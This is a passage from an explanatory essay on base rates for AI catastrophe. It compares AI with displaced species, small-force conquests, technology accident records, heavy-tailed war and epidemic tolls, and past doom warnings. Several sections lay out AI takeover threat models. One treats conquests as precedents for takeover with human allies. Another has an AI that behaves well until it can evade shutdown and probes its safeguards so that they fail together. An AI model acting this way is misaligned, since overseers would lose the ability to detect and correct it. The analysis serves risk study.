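| Known extinction threats | Extinction | 0–0.056% | 0.0054% | 0.0004% |
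| Past inventions | Extinction | 0.61–6.3% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Current AI systems | Extinction | 0–0.104% | 0.072% | 0.139% |
| Product defects | A serious defect | almost 0–58.5% | 2.3% | 0.065% |
| Species displaced by a more capable one | Share of resources taken | almost 0–50% | 6.0% | 0.014% |
| Governments and corporations | Share of resources held | 4.7–50% | 20% | 29% |
| Past inventions | Transformation of the world | 1.25–17.8% | 13.7% | 9.2% |
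| Current AI systems | Share of the economy automated | 34–69% | 30.5% | 55.8% |

### Species displaced by a more intelligent one

Freitas-Groff gives this class the most weight, partly because much of the worry about AI is already based on the comparison. He quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who observed that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that humanity's fate could likewise come to depend on a machine superintelligence.

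About half of all species of megafauna (large animals such as mammoths) and two thirds of megafauna genera died out shortly after humans arrived. On present trends, about 16% of all mammal species could go extinct within a century. The reference class also includes invasive species, which suddenly bring new abilities to a place. Each mammal predator that people introduced to an island raised a bird species' risk of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while introduced herbivores had no effect.

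Freitas-Groff gets the low end of the range by dividing the human figures by the number of great ape species, which is eight, or of primate species, about 450. He does this because, as far as he knows, no other intelligent species has driven many others extinct. The 50% for megafauna then falls to 6.25% or 0.11%. Dividing by eight averages over all the great ape species, counting seven as zero, so it gives the damage to expect from a great ape species picked at random. That is a strange comparison for an AI that is, by definition, more capable than humans. Freitas-Groff concedes that AI could be a bigger threat to humans than humans were to other animals.

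The best reason to use this class is that most arguments about dangerous AI are about intelligence in general. One is that almost any goal gives an intelligent agent a reason to gather resources and protect itself. If that is right, it should apply to animals too, and we can check it against the fossil record.

Critics can reply that humans killed animals by hunting them and spreading disease, which may be irrelevant to how an AI would behave. Freitas-Groff considers hunting and disease examples of a more general pattern, in which a species expands without regard for its neighbours. But extinctions usually have several causes, as *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes* notes, so it is hard to say how many were due to humans alone. Another difference is that people design AI systems, whereas mammoths had no influence on what humans were like.

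In the Americas and Australia, where humans appeared abruptly, 62–80% of megafauna died out, compared with 11–26% in Africa and Eurasia. This difference suggests that the risk from AI might depend on how suddenly it arrives.

A reader commenting on *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* suggested that the other human species alive when *Homo sapiens* appeared would be a closer comparison. Freitas-Groff had looked into this and thought that *Homo sapiens* might have wiped out about one of some 18 species, probably the Neanderthals, and that climate change explained most of the other losses. That gives a rate of about 6%, but he left the comparison out because he found the evidence too unclear.

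### Threats, institutions, inventions and products

Estimates for known threats to human survival are far lower. This class contains estimates with some empirical basis, for dangers such as large asteroids, supernovae and nuclear war. The highest is for bioterrorism. If deaths in attacks follow a power law, the chance of an attack that kills 8 billion people is about 1 in 90,000 a year, or 0.056% over fifty years. One argument for using this class is that killing every human is difficult whatever the cause, and AI is one more thing that people argue could do it. However, the figures could be too low for AI, because an AI pursuing a goal might seek out survivors, unlike an asteroid. They could also be too high, because the evidence that a large asteroid could end humanity is much better than the evidence that AI could.

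Governments and corporations combine the minds of many people, so they are arguably the only superhuman agents that already exist. Freitas-Groff measures their share of resources with figures such as government spending, which is 44% of US GDP, and corporate ownership of more than half of the world's assets. He then halves the shares to give equal weight to AI gathering resources as slowly as people did and to AI gathering them much faster. This reference class is evidence that powerful organisations can take over a large part of the economy without killing anyone. But these organisations consist of people, who often hand over their resources willingly and get something back, and it is unclear which resources belong to the organisation and which to its members.

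The class of past inventions is the one AI most obviously belongs to. Freitas-Groff went through a list of historic inventions and picked those that someone at the time might reasonably have expected to cause a catastrophe on the scale of extinction. None of them did. He applied the Jeffreys prior, also written Beta(0.5, 0.5), so with no extinctions in n inventions the chance for the next one is

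0.5 / (n + 1).

Everything therefore depends on how many inventions count.

| Inventions counted | n | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Only nuclear weapons | 1 | 25% |
| A number based on how many of today's emerging technologies seem to threaten extinction | about 7 | 6.3% |
| Categories of threatening invention | about 9 | 5% |
| Every threatening invention separately | about 81 | 0.61% |
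| A thousand inventions of all kinds | 1,000 | 0.05% |

The three middle rows are Freitas-Groff's, with n worked out from his results, and the other two show how much the estimate can vary. He expects his figures to be too high because the prior starts at 50% and ignores humanity's long survival. However, nuclear weapons are counted as an invention that turned out to be safe, though they could still cause a catastrophe. The record is more useful for estimating how often inventions transform the world, because some have done so. The estimated rate is 17.8% for inventions that looked potentially transformative in advance and 1.25% for historic inventions in general.

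Current AI systems are the most similar to future ones in how they work, but they have caused so few deaths that there is almost nothing to extrapolate from. Freitas-Groff fitted several statistical distributions to the deaths in a database of AI incidents and extended them to 8 billion. None of the distributions fitted the data, and he advises great scepticism about the results. There is also a mistake somewhere in his summary, because for this class it gives one average above the highest estimate of extinction risk and another below the lowest estimate of automation.

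The main problem is that harm done by systems too weak to take control is poor evidence about systems that could, and better data would not fix this. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's conclusion that today's systems are not capable of causing humanity to lose control, though it adds that some AI agents have recently acted autonomously and maliciously. The automation figures have a different weakness, since people may still own and direct the machines that do 60% of the work.

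Product defects are the reference class with the best data, but they are probably the least relevant. Within fifty years of production, manufacturers recall 58.5% of car models for some fault, and 8% for a fault that could kill. The chance of dying from defective meat is about 1 in 5 billion. The class is relevant if misalignment is a kind of manufacturing defect, but it is unclear which sort of recall corresponds to a catastrophe. Recalls also become more common as regulators become stricter, so a high recall rate can be a sign of safety.

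### What the averages hide

For species extinctions, averaging probabilities gives a figure about 13 times as high as averaging log odds, because very low estimates pull down an average of log odds much more. For example, three of the estimates for megafauna are 50%, 6.25% and 0.11%. Their average is 18.8%, and it would hardly change if the lowest figure were a thousand times lower. Averaging their log odds gives 4.0%, which the same change would cut to about 0.4%. An average of log odds is therefore very sensitive to choices such as dividing by 450 primates. Freitas-Groff replaces zeros with the next-lowest figure because a single zero would make the whole average zero.

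Across all the classes, the two methods give extinction probabilities of 3.75% and 0.03%, which differ by a factor of more than 100. Allowing for other ways of interpreting and combining the classes, he puts the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. Most of these figures cover the fifty years after superhuman AI appears, so they apply to 2070 only if such AI appears almost immediately.

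He puts the expected share of human resources under AI control much higher, between 5% and 60%, with averages of 16% and 26%. This surprised him. But these figures combine shares of land, shares of GDP and the chance that an invention transforms the world, which are very different things. In the forum comments, he explained that they estimate how much of civilisation's future will depend on what AI systems do, and that humans could still be directing those systems. They are not estimates of the chance of a hostile takeover. He also said that his final probabilities for all these outcomes were higher than those in the report, which he meant as a starting point.

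### Conquests and coups

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) compares AI takeover to three cases in which small forces conquered much larger powers. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and had conquered the Aztec capital by 1521. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire with 168 soldiers and captured its emperor. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and by 1513 he had seized ports that gave Portugal control of much of the trade in the Indian Ocean. All three forces had better weapons than their opponents, but not overwhelmingly better. They knew little about the places they invaded, and they often fought among themselves. Kokotajlo concludes that an AI might need only a moderate advantage in technology and cunning to take over.

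One commenter objected that European diseases were the main cause of the conquests in the Americas. Europeans failed to conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African states had no better technology than the Aztecs, and Africans were immune to the diseases that had devastated the Americas. Kokotajlo at first added a caveat that such conquests might need a time of chaos, but withdrew it after reading three long histories of the subject. Disease played no part in Afonso's success.

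The archaeologist David Carballo, in Oxford University Press' *Native conquistadors* (2021), calls the story of Cortés toppling an empire with 500 Spaniards a myth, because tens of thousands of warriors from Tlaxcala and elsewhere fought beside them. Kokotajlo's account includes these allies, who by his figures outnumbered the Spanish by at least 80 to 1 in the final assault. Their role makes the conquest a worse precedent for a small force winning alone, but perhaps a better one for AI, which would probably need human help. Carballo adds that the allies expected the Spanish to rule as Mesoamerican powers did, by taxing other cities and otherwise leaving them alone. An AI's human allies could misjudge its intentions just as badly.

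*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses the 1973 Chilean coup in a similar way. The armed forces ended 46 years of democratic rule in a single day, and such a conspiracy may show few signs beforehand.

The conquests are good evidence that a small force can sometimes take over a much larger society, but they don't show how often this happens, so they don't give a base rate. In the terms Kokotajlo later proposed, they are analogies. He denies picking only favourable cases, pointing out that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas. But he found Afonso by looking for a third success, and nobody has counted the small expeditions that failed.

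### The argument that AI has no reference class

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, reject all such comparisons as a basis for numerical estimates. They argue that a base rate is reliable only to the extent that the process behind the past cases resembles the process behind the new one. Coin tosses meet this condition almost perfectly. Car accidents meet it well enough for insurers, whose estimates might vary by 20% depending on the data they use. Political events meet it less well, and human extinction caused by AI meets it even less.

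They then consider the reference classes people have proposed, including animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. The main uncertainties about AI are whether anyone will build a superintelligent system and whether people would lose control of it. They think none of these classes is informative about either, because no animal species built the species that displaced it and no factory accident involved a machine trying to avoid being switched off.

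No event has a single correct reference class, and they call AI's difference from other events "a matter of degree, not kind". But they argue that the resemblance is too weak for a government to justify costly restrictions with a number based on it. They contrast this with asteroid impacts. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small ones and can use physics to extrapolate to large ones that nobody has seen. There is no similar record of small losses of control over AI, and no theory for extrapolating from them to a large one.

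Narayanan and Kapoor still compare AI with electricity when they discuss the economy. That is consistent with their test, because firms may well adopt AI much as they adopted electricity.

### What is left without reference classes

One argument for using reference classes is that forecasters who reject all of them will fall back on unaided judgement, which is worse. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) cites a survey in which 1,321 AI researchers gave estimates from 0% to 100% for the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. When Kauk put the same question to 241 language models, the median estimate was 10%, and 90% of the estimates lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. This agreement is only weak evidence that the estimates are accurate, because the models probably learned from many of the same texts.

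Narayanan and Kapoor accept that unaided judgement is no better, and call such estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". They also argue that a good track record cannot make them trustworthy, because Brier scores barely change when a forecaster misjudges very small probabilities. Suppose two forecasters always know the true probability of an event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. If they answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take about a trillion questions to tell reliably from their scores which is better. About 80,000 would be enough if they answered the same questions, but no forecaster is likely to answer that many either.

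Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should do without numerical estimates of AI risk and choose policies that make sense whether the risk is high or low. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, doubts that this is possible. Hickman points out that Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, and asks by how much. Anyone who calls a danger negligible or a policy too costly has an estimate in mind, and stating it as a number at least lets other people see it.

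Hickman also thinks that forecasts help show what would change someone's mind. Suppose a cyberattack using AI shuts down the US power grid for a day. Someone who had put the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and thought such an attack very unlikely might raise their estimate tenfold. Someone who had put the risk at 10% and expected such attacks would hardly change theirs. This is a good reason to write forecasts down, but it doesn't make the initial figures more accurate.

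### Reference class tennis

These arguments often become what Yudkowsky calls "reference class tennis". A sceptic says that people have made a hundred major inventions and none killed everyone. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* cites the base rate for human extinction, which is zero, but calls this only mildly comforting. An opponent replies that more intelligent human species have replaced less intelligent ones about a dozen times, and that the older species always disappeared. That count gives a rate close to 100%, but Freitas-Groff got about 6% from the same family tree by counting how many species *Homo sapiens* wiped out.

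More examples will not settle such a dispute, because each side has chosen a class that fits its theory of what AI is. *The Outside View isn't magic* (2017) argues that the dispute ends only when somebody has a good explanation of the cases. Schools judged by test scores, for example, find ways to raise scores without teaching more. Central banks can target GDP without much trouble, because no single company can gain by distorting it. Once people understand that targets cause problems when those with a reason to cheat control the measure, they no longer need to argue about whether a central bank is like a school. Nobody has a comparably good explanation of when a more capable agent takes control from a less capable one.

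Freitas-Groff thinks comparing reference classes is informative, because some classes are more plausible than others and the spread of results indicates which estimates are reasonable. The argument about the spread is weak, since the classes may all be irrelevant and the true risk may lie outside their range. Even if the risk lies within it, a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 rules out almost no policy. His results therefore support Narayanan and Kapoor, who seem to be right that no particular probability of extinction follows from the historical record. But they have not shown that the risk is low, and such a limited record doesn't justify confidence that AI is either safe or dangerous.

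His better argument is that the exercise shows which comparison a person's estimate must rely on. Among his classes, only the fate of the megafauna supports an estimate of the chance of extinction well above one in two, and only known threats, such as asteroids and current AI systems, consistently support one below about one in a thousand. Two people with those estimates disagree about whether a superhuman AI would be more like a new species with its own aims or a hazard with none. They can look for evidence on that without first agreeing on a reference class, for example by testing whether AI systems resist being shut down.

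## Accident rates of new technologies and the death tolls of the worst disasters

If advanced AI is more like a hazard than a rival species, the safety records of earlier technologies are a natural reference class. People have counted boiler explosions, air crashes and reactor meltdowns, often alongside how much the technology was used. A forecast of deaths from accidents has two parts, how often accidents happen and how large they get. If there are λ accidents a year, the expected number of deaths a year is

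λ × E[X],

where E[X] is the average number of people an accident kills. The two can move in opposite directions, and safety records measure the first much better than the second.

### Steamboats, cars and airliners

Steamboat boiler explosions led to the first American federal safety law, in 1838. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) compares explosions on the country's western rivers with the distance passengers and crew travelled. It also gives figures for cars, and TIME (1940) printed similar ones for airlines. The table converts all three sets of figures to deaths per 100 million miles.

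| Technology in the United States | Early rate | Later rate |
|---|---|---|
| Steamboats, boiler explosions only | 20 (1825–29) | 2.8 (1853–60) |
| Cars | 18 (1923–27) | 2.6 (1987) |
| Scheduled airlines, passengers only | 4.5 to 10 (1933–38) | 1.2 (1939) |

The comparison is rough because the car figures are per mile driven and the others are per person-mile. Still, the early rates are surprisingly similar, and all of them later fell to a fraction of those levels.

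The steamboat figures help separate the effects of experience and regulation. Explosions per mile fell by nearly 80% between the late 1820s and 1848–52, a period with little effective regulation. Langlois and colleagues found that the 1838 law had no measurable effect. It required inspections but set no standards for them, and the inspectors' only income was a $5 fee from the boat's owner. Better equipment probably did more to reduce explosions. Most explosions happened at or near docks, because the pump that fed water to the boiler ran off the main drive shaft and stopped when the boat did. By 1852 many boats had a separate pump that kept working.

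A second law, in 1852, required inspectors to test each boiler every year at one and a half times its working pressure. Between 1853 and 1860, explosions per mile were roughly 60% below the rate projected from the earlier trend. Other causes may explain part of that drop, but the timing fits the law well.

Before 1852, deaths per mile fell much less than explosions per mile, because explosions became deadlier as boats grew larger and more crowded. An average explosion killed about five people in the late 1820s and about thirteen around 1850.

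Airline safety has been improving for much longer. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *U.S. Air Carrier Safety Data* lists 17 fatal accidents in 1.13 billion aircraft-miles in 1960 and two in 7.56 billion in 2009, so the rate fell by more than 98%. Most of the danger is in taking off and landing, so some researchers prefer to count by flight or by passenger. According to MIT News, the worldwide risk of death per passenger boarding fell from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* credits regulation, training and better technology for the improvement. Airbus has an interest in praising new aircraft, but in 2025 its newest generation had about a third of the previous generation's fatal accident rate.

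Even aviation statistics depend on what people decide to count. The airline association IATA (2026) lists eight fatal accidents in 2025, while Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) lists three. IATA counts propeller aircraft as well as jets. Boeing left out the Air India crash in Ahmedabad, the deadliest of the year, because the crash's official category was still "unknown" when the summary came out.

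### Nuclear power and the engineers' forecast

Accident rates for nuclear reactors are usually given per reactor-year, which is one reactor operating for one year. Nuclear power is an especially useful case because engineers published a forecast before there was much of a record. By then, American commercial reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years without a meltdown, which was too little operating time to show that meltdowns were rare.

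The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) used an inside view. It listed thousands of sequences of failures that could melt a reactor's core, estimated the probability of each from the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators, and added up the probabilities. The result was one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years.

Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, counts eight commercial reactors whose cores had partly or wholly melted by the end of 2012, including three at Fukushima in Japan. The world had about 15,247 reactor-years of experience by then, so one core had melted per 1,906 reactor-years. That is more than ten times the predicted rate, at which the expected number was 0.76. If Fukushima counts as a single accident, the total falls to six, but the chance of six or more at the predicted rate was still about 1 in 7,000.

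This comparison is a little unfair to the 1975 engineers, who studied only American water-cooled reactors. Those reactors had one core-damage accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, in about 3,840 reactor-years. If the forecast was right, there was a 17% chance of at least one accident in that time, so the American record does not refute it. The forecast looks much worse when judged against the broader reference class used in the comparison.

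*Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) defends the engineers' method by arguing that reactors differ too much in design, location and regulation to form one class, and that global averages ignore improvements made after accidents. The global estimates it collects also range from one accident per 10,000 reactor-years to one per 500, depending on which reactors and accidents people include. But if every plant is its own class, there will never be enough accidents to check the engineers' figures.

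Raju mainly criticizes the manufacturers of newer reactors, who have claimed accident rates between one in 1.4 million and one in 10 million reactor-years. He calculates that such rates are virtually impossible to reconcile with the worldwide accident record, even allowing for large safety improvements over time. A new design could still be far safer than its predecessors, but its maker can't cite the historical record as evidence for that.

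The standard explanation for accident forecasts that are too low is that parts fail together. In 1966 General Electric argued that a catastrophe at one of its reactors had a one-in-a-million chance per year, because three systems would all have to fail and each did so once in a hundred years. Multiplying those rates is valid only if the failures are independent. The Fukushima complex had 13 backup generators, and Raju calculates that if each had an independent 10% chance of failing in a given year, twelve would fail together about once in 100 billion years. A single tsunami disabled twelve of them. The failure rates that engineers used for individual components were mostly about right, according to Siu and colleagues, but combining them was difficult.

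It is unclear how much safer reactors have become. Rose and Sweeting estimated one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years and found little or no sign of learning from past accidents, depending on the database they used. In the United States, engineers' estimates of the risk fell by about half between the mid-1990s and 2016, because of changes to both the plants and the models. There have been too few accidents to tell whether the actual risk also fell.

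### What to divide AI incidents by

Miles and reactor-years are useful units for accident rates because each mile or year carries a roughly similar risk. AI has no such unit, and a forecaster who counted harm per user, per question, per hour of independent work or per model released would get different trends. Correcting a spelling mistake and running a company's servers for an hour are both uses of AI, but their risks are very different.

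The number of incidents, which is the numerator of an accident rate, is also poorly measured. Stanford HAI (2026), the university's institute for human-centred AI, reports that the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. If AI use grew by more than 55%, recorded incidents per use fell. The OECD's monitor, which collects reports automatically and counts more broadly, recorded 435 incidents in January 2026 alone, according to AI News.

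These databases include only incidents that get reported. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI caused it, record it and report it, and then whoever runs the database has to find the report and judge it relevant. If half of the incidents that reach each filter pass it, 1 in 64 ends up in the database. If that share rises to 60%, the count roughly triples without any change in the number of incidents.

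The filters also make some kinds of harm more likely to be recorded than others. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that the AI Incident Database relies almost entirely on English-language news outlets, which favour surprising or controversial stories. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, reports that large AI companies are overrepresented. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of incidents involving children, points out that gradual harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot seldom produce a single event to report.

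Dividing incident counts by usage doesn't remove these biases. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) does this calculation for insurers and explains why the result is hard to interpret. When AI gets more attention, people both use it more and report more incidents, so the two rise together even if the technology is no more dangerous. Later, when AI is routine, journalists may stop covering failures that would once have made the news. Misuse reports from AI companies also depend on how much each company invests in detection, since those that invest more find more misuse. Incident and misuse reports show what can go wrong, but counting them doesn't give a reliable accident rate.

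Driverless cars are the exception, because their mileage can be measured and their crash rate compared with that of human drivers. Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Fortune, "Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...", November 2026). This is the company's own analysis, but over that many miles the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

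The same mileage is much less useful for comparing death rates. American drivers have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so we would expect about three over that distance, too few for a precise comparison. The mileage is even less useful for estimating the risk of rare failures that affect many cars at once. In November 2026, California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars entered a construction closure. Waymo says nobody was hurt, so the episode adds nothing to the count of injury crashes. But it is a warning sign that several cars made the same mistake, because a fault in shared software, unlike a drunk driver, can affect a whole fleet.

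US nuclear regulators partly make up for the shortage of data on serious accidents by examining smaller failures at reactors and estimating how likely each one was to have led to core damage. AI developers could do something similar by publishing how often their systems evade a safeguard per million tasks. This would give a rate of evasions, but turning it into a rate of catastrophes would require an estimate of how often an evasion leads to a catastrophe, and nobody has seen that happen.

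### Heavy tails

Accident rates are a poor guide to total deaths when a few events account for most of them. The airline accident rate fell slightly in 2025, but deaths rose from 244 to 394. New Mobility News' *IATA Safety Report 2025* (2026) attributes the rise to two crashes that caused about three quarters of the year's deaths. The sinking of the *Lady Elgin* also caused 300 of the 474 steamboat deaths from all causes in 1860, according to an inspector's figures printed in Scientific American.

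An airliner or a steamboat can only kill so many people. Wars and epidemics have no such low ceiling, and their death tolls follow something close to the power law that also describes overruns on IT projects. If m is the smallest event counted, the chance that an event kills more than x people is

P(X > x) = (m/x)^a.

As with IT overruns, a smaller exponent means a heavier tail. The table takes m as 10,000 deaths.

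| Deaths exceed | a = 0.5 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10% | 1% |
| 100 million | 1% | 0.01% |
| 8 billion | 0.1% | 1 in 800,000 |

The last row is roughly the world's population. Doubling a makes extinction about 900 times less likely, but an event with a million deaths only ten times less likely. Researchers therefore have to estimate a precisely, and the standard error of the usual estimate is about a/√n for n past events. With 25 events and an estimate of 0.5, the standard error is 0.1. One standard error below the estimate, at 0.4, the chance of extinction per event is 0.43%, and one above, at 0.6, it is 0.03%.

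When a is 1 or less, the average of past death tolls does not converge, so it gives no reliable estimate of E[X] in the formula for expected deaths.

### What the studies of wars and epidemics found

The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson discovered the pattern in wars. In *Statistics of Deadly Quarrels* (1960), he grouped conflicts since 1820 by the number of people they killed. Wars were roughly a third as common with each tenfold increase in deaths, which corresponds to an a of about 0.5. The two world wars accounted for about three fifths of all the deaths he counted, including murders.

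Aaron Clauset got a similar figure from better data in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), which covers 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He estimated a at 0.53 for wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths. If the pattern holds and wars keep starting at the same rate, the median wait for a war with a billion battle deaths is about 1,300 years, with an uncertainty range from a few centuries to more than ten thousand years.

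In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2016), Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb looked much further back, at 565 conflicts from the past two thousand years, and also found a tail exponent (α) below 1. They estimated that the true average death toll is at least three times the average in the record, because the record is too short to contain enough of the worst wars. In *Tail risk of contagious diseases* (2020), they found a similarly heavy tail for 72 epidemics since 429 BCE.

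Old death tolls are often guesses, and chroniclers were more likely to record large disasters than small ones. Cirillo and Taleb tested their results by varying the figures and dropping some events, and the tail stayed heavy. These tests deal with random errors better than with missing events, because they use only epidemics that were recorded.

*Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2021), by Marco Marani and colleagues, avoids the oldest records by starting in 1600. It measures each epidemic by the share of the population it killed per year. The frequency of epidemics changed a great deal, but the distribution of their intensity kept the same shape, again with a tail that falls slowly. This supports estimating frequency and intensity separately, because medicine and sanitation can make epidemics rarer without changing how the worst compare with the rest.

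### Has war declined?

If the world has become more peaceful, old wars are a poor reference class for new ones. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence has declined over the long run, and that the absence of war between great powers since 1945 is part of the decline. Cirillo and Taleb replied that the largest wars are so rare that a few decades without one are no evidence of a trend.

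Two world wars in about 180 years is an average of one every 90 years. At that rate, there is a 41% chance of going 81 years without another, so the peace since 1945 is unremarkable. Clauset calculates that it would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant change.

However, a test that needs more than a century to detect a change can't show that nothing has changed. In *Statistical sightings of better angels* (2020), Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Mokleiv Nygård looked at wars of all sizes, not only the largest, and found evidence of a shift towards less deadly wars, most likely in 1950. Medium-sized wars are more common, so a change in them can be detected sooner, but it may not extend to the very largest wars.

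Nuclear weapons may have made great wars rarer but larger, as happened with explosions on later steamboats. If so, eighty years without a great war is good evidence about how often such wars occur, but almost no evidence about how large the next one would be.

### Beyond the largest event on record

The Second World War killed perhaps 70 million people, about 3% of the world's population. Using the formula to estimate the chance of extinction means extending the curve to an event more than a hundred times as deadly. The usual justification is that the same law has held from thousands of deaths to tens of millions. But other curves fit the same data almost as well and fall much faster beyond it. We can't choose between them statistically without data in that range, so the choice depends on what causes the pattern. For instance, wars grow by drawing in more countries, and the number of countries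 is limited.

Humanity's long survival is one check on extending the curve to the deadliest pandemics. According to Duke University's announcement of Marani's study, a pandemic capable of killing everyone is statistically likely within 12,000 years. If the chance of one were 50% in each 12,000-year period, humans would have had about a 1 in 100,000 chance of surviving the last 200,000 years. The danger may be greater now, because ancient people lived in small, scattered groups and did not fly, but more likely the curve doesn't extend that far.

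The population also sets a limit, because a war can't kill more people than exist. Cirillo and Taleb deal with this by stretching the scale. If H is the world's population, they replace each death toll x with

z = m − H ln((H − x)/(H − m)),

and fit the power law to z. For all the wars on record, z is almost the same as x. It grows rapidly as x approaches H, and becomes infinite when everyone dies. With H at 8 billion, m at 10,000 and a at 0.5, the chance that an event leaves at most one survivor is 0.02%, compared with 0.1% from the simple formula. The chance that it leaves nobody is exactly zero.

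That zero comes from the choice of formula and is not a finding about wars. Treating every result above 8 billion as an extinction would be equally valid, and it gives 0.1% again. The data fit both versions, because the versions differ only for disasters far worse than any on record.

### Random hazards and systems with goals

The general lessons about heavy tails probably apply to AI. If AI accidents have a heavy tail, thousands of minor incidents are a poor guide to how bad the worst one could be, and the danger can grow even while the accident rate falls. The accident rate becomes less reassuring as companies give AI systems more responsibility and run copies of the same model in many places, because one flaw can then cause many failures at once. Several safeguards built on the same model could also miss the same problems, and multiplying their failure rates to estimate the chance that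 all of them fail would repeat General Electric's mistake.

The exponent a = 0.5 describes how wars between human societies grow, and there is no reason to expect AI accidents to have the same exponent. Freitas-Groff tried and failed to fit a curve to deaths in AI incidents.

The accident record may also mislead if an AI system acts on goals of its own. A boiler doesn't adapt to its safety valve, so each improvement lowers the risk, and small explosions show how large ones might happen. An AI system that wanted to avoid being shut down might behave well until it could succeed. Its record would contain few small incidents before a large one, so a long safe period would be weaker evidence of safety than it is for a boiler. The system could also look for weaknesses in its safeguards, making them fail together far more often than they would by chance.

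Wars are the closest of these comparisons, because armies also have goals and adapt to their opponents. But the people who fight wars nearly always want some people to survive, if only their own side, and usually stop once the enemy surrenders. An AI system might have no such reason to stop, or it might have no reason to kill anyone. The distribution of death tolls from AI could therefore have a heavier or lighter tail than that of wars, depending on the system's goals and abilities, and we can't learn about either from the death tolls of wars and epidemics.

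## How often past warnings about technologies came true

Critics of AI risk often appeal to the record of harms that people feared, rather than to accident records, which cover harms that happened. In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, James Lewis calls AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong, among them overpopulation and peak oil. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) has a similar list, from nuclear war to global warming.

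Lewis's base-rate argument uses past warnings as its reference class and mixes two claims. The first is that people fear every new technology. If so, alarm is equally likely whether a technology is dangerous or harmless, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it is not evidence either way. The chance that AI is dangerous would then be whatever it was before anyone raised the alarm, which need not be low. The second claim is that the fears nearly always prove false. That would be a reason for calm, but supporting it requires counting how many past warnings came true. Lewis himself makes an exception for nuclear weapons, which he agrees posed an existential threat.

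### What a count would need

A fair count starts with a *sampling frame*, a rule for choosing warnings without looking at how they turned out. For example, a researcher might take every warning about a new technology that three newspapers printed between 1900 and 1990. Anyone who works from memory will mostly collect warnings that are famous for being right or silly. The forum post *please someone make a dataset of supposed cases of tech* asks for a dataset of this kind and suggests spending up to $20,000 on it. The post also asks that the dataset record whether the people giving the warning were building the technology themselves, and whether their claims could have survived scrutiny at the time.

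The researcher also has to decide what counts as a warning, including who made it, how specific it was and how grave the harm would be. Vague warnings are hard to score, and specific ones can be too. One 2019 prediction was that a pandemic would quickly cause tens of millions of deaths. Lewis counts it as a failure because Covid-19 killed 7 million people in three years. Seven million is the official count, and the World Health Organization estimated nearly 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone. A researcher might still call the prediction wrong on the death toll, but would call it a striking success if scoring only whether a deadly pandemic was coming.

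Whether a warning came true depends on what counts as harm, and that changes over time. In *the doomers were right*, algon33 argues that earlier generations often foresaw real losses. We no longer recite poetry or sing together as people once did, but few of us mind, so we count the warning as false. Harm can also be unproven because the research is unfinished. According to the University of Cambridge, the psychologist Amy Orben and a colleague have warned that studies of digital technology, including AI, move too slowly to keep up with the products.

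The hardest cases are harms that people prevented. Most warnings are that something bad will happen unless people act. If people act and nothing happens, the danger may have been real or imaginary. Leaving out the warnings that people heeded doesn't solve this, because people are more likely to heed the sound ones. Suppose 40 of 100 warnings are sound, and people act in time on 30 of those and on 10 of the unsound ones. Harm then follows only 10% of all the warnings and 17% of the 60 that nobody heeded, even though 40% were sound.

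### Six warnings scored twice

The table scores six well-known warnings under two rules. Under the stricter rule, a warning came true if the predicted harm occurred on roughly the predicted scale. Under the looser one, it came true if the danger was real, even if people averted it.

| Warning | What happened | Harm occurred | Danger was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos damages health (1898) | Industry used it for most of the next century, and it killed many people | Yes | Yes |
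| CFCs, gases used in fridges and spray cans, destroy the ozone layer (1974) | Ozone thinned, and governments began phasing the gases out | No | Yes |
| Recombinant DNA, or gene splicing, could create dangerous organisms (1974) | Scientists paused some experiments, then resumed under strict rules, with no known epidemic | No | No |
| The Y2K bug will crash computers in 2000 | Programmers fixed most systems, and few failures were serious | No | Yes |
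| Overpopulation will starve hundreds of millions in the 1970s (1968) | Famines killed far fewer, and the world's death rate fell | No | No |
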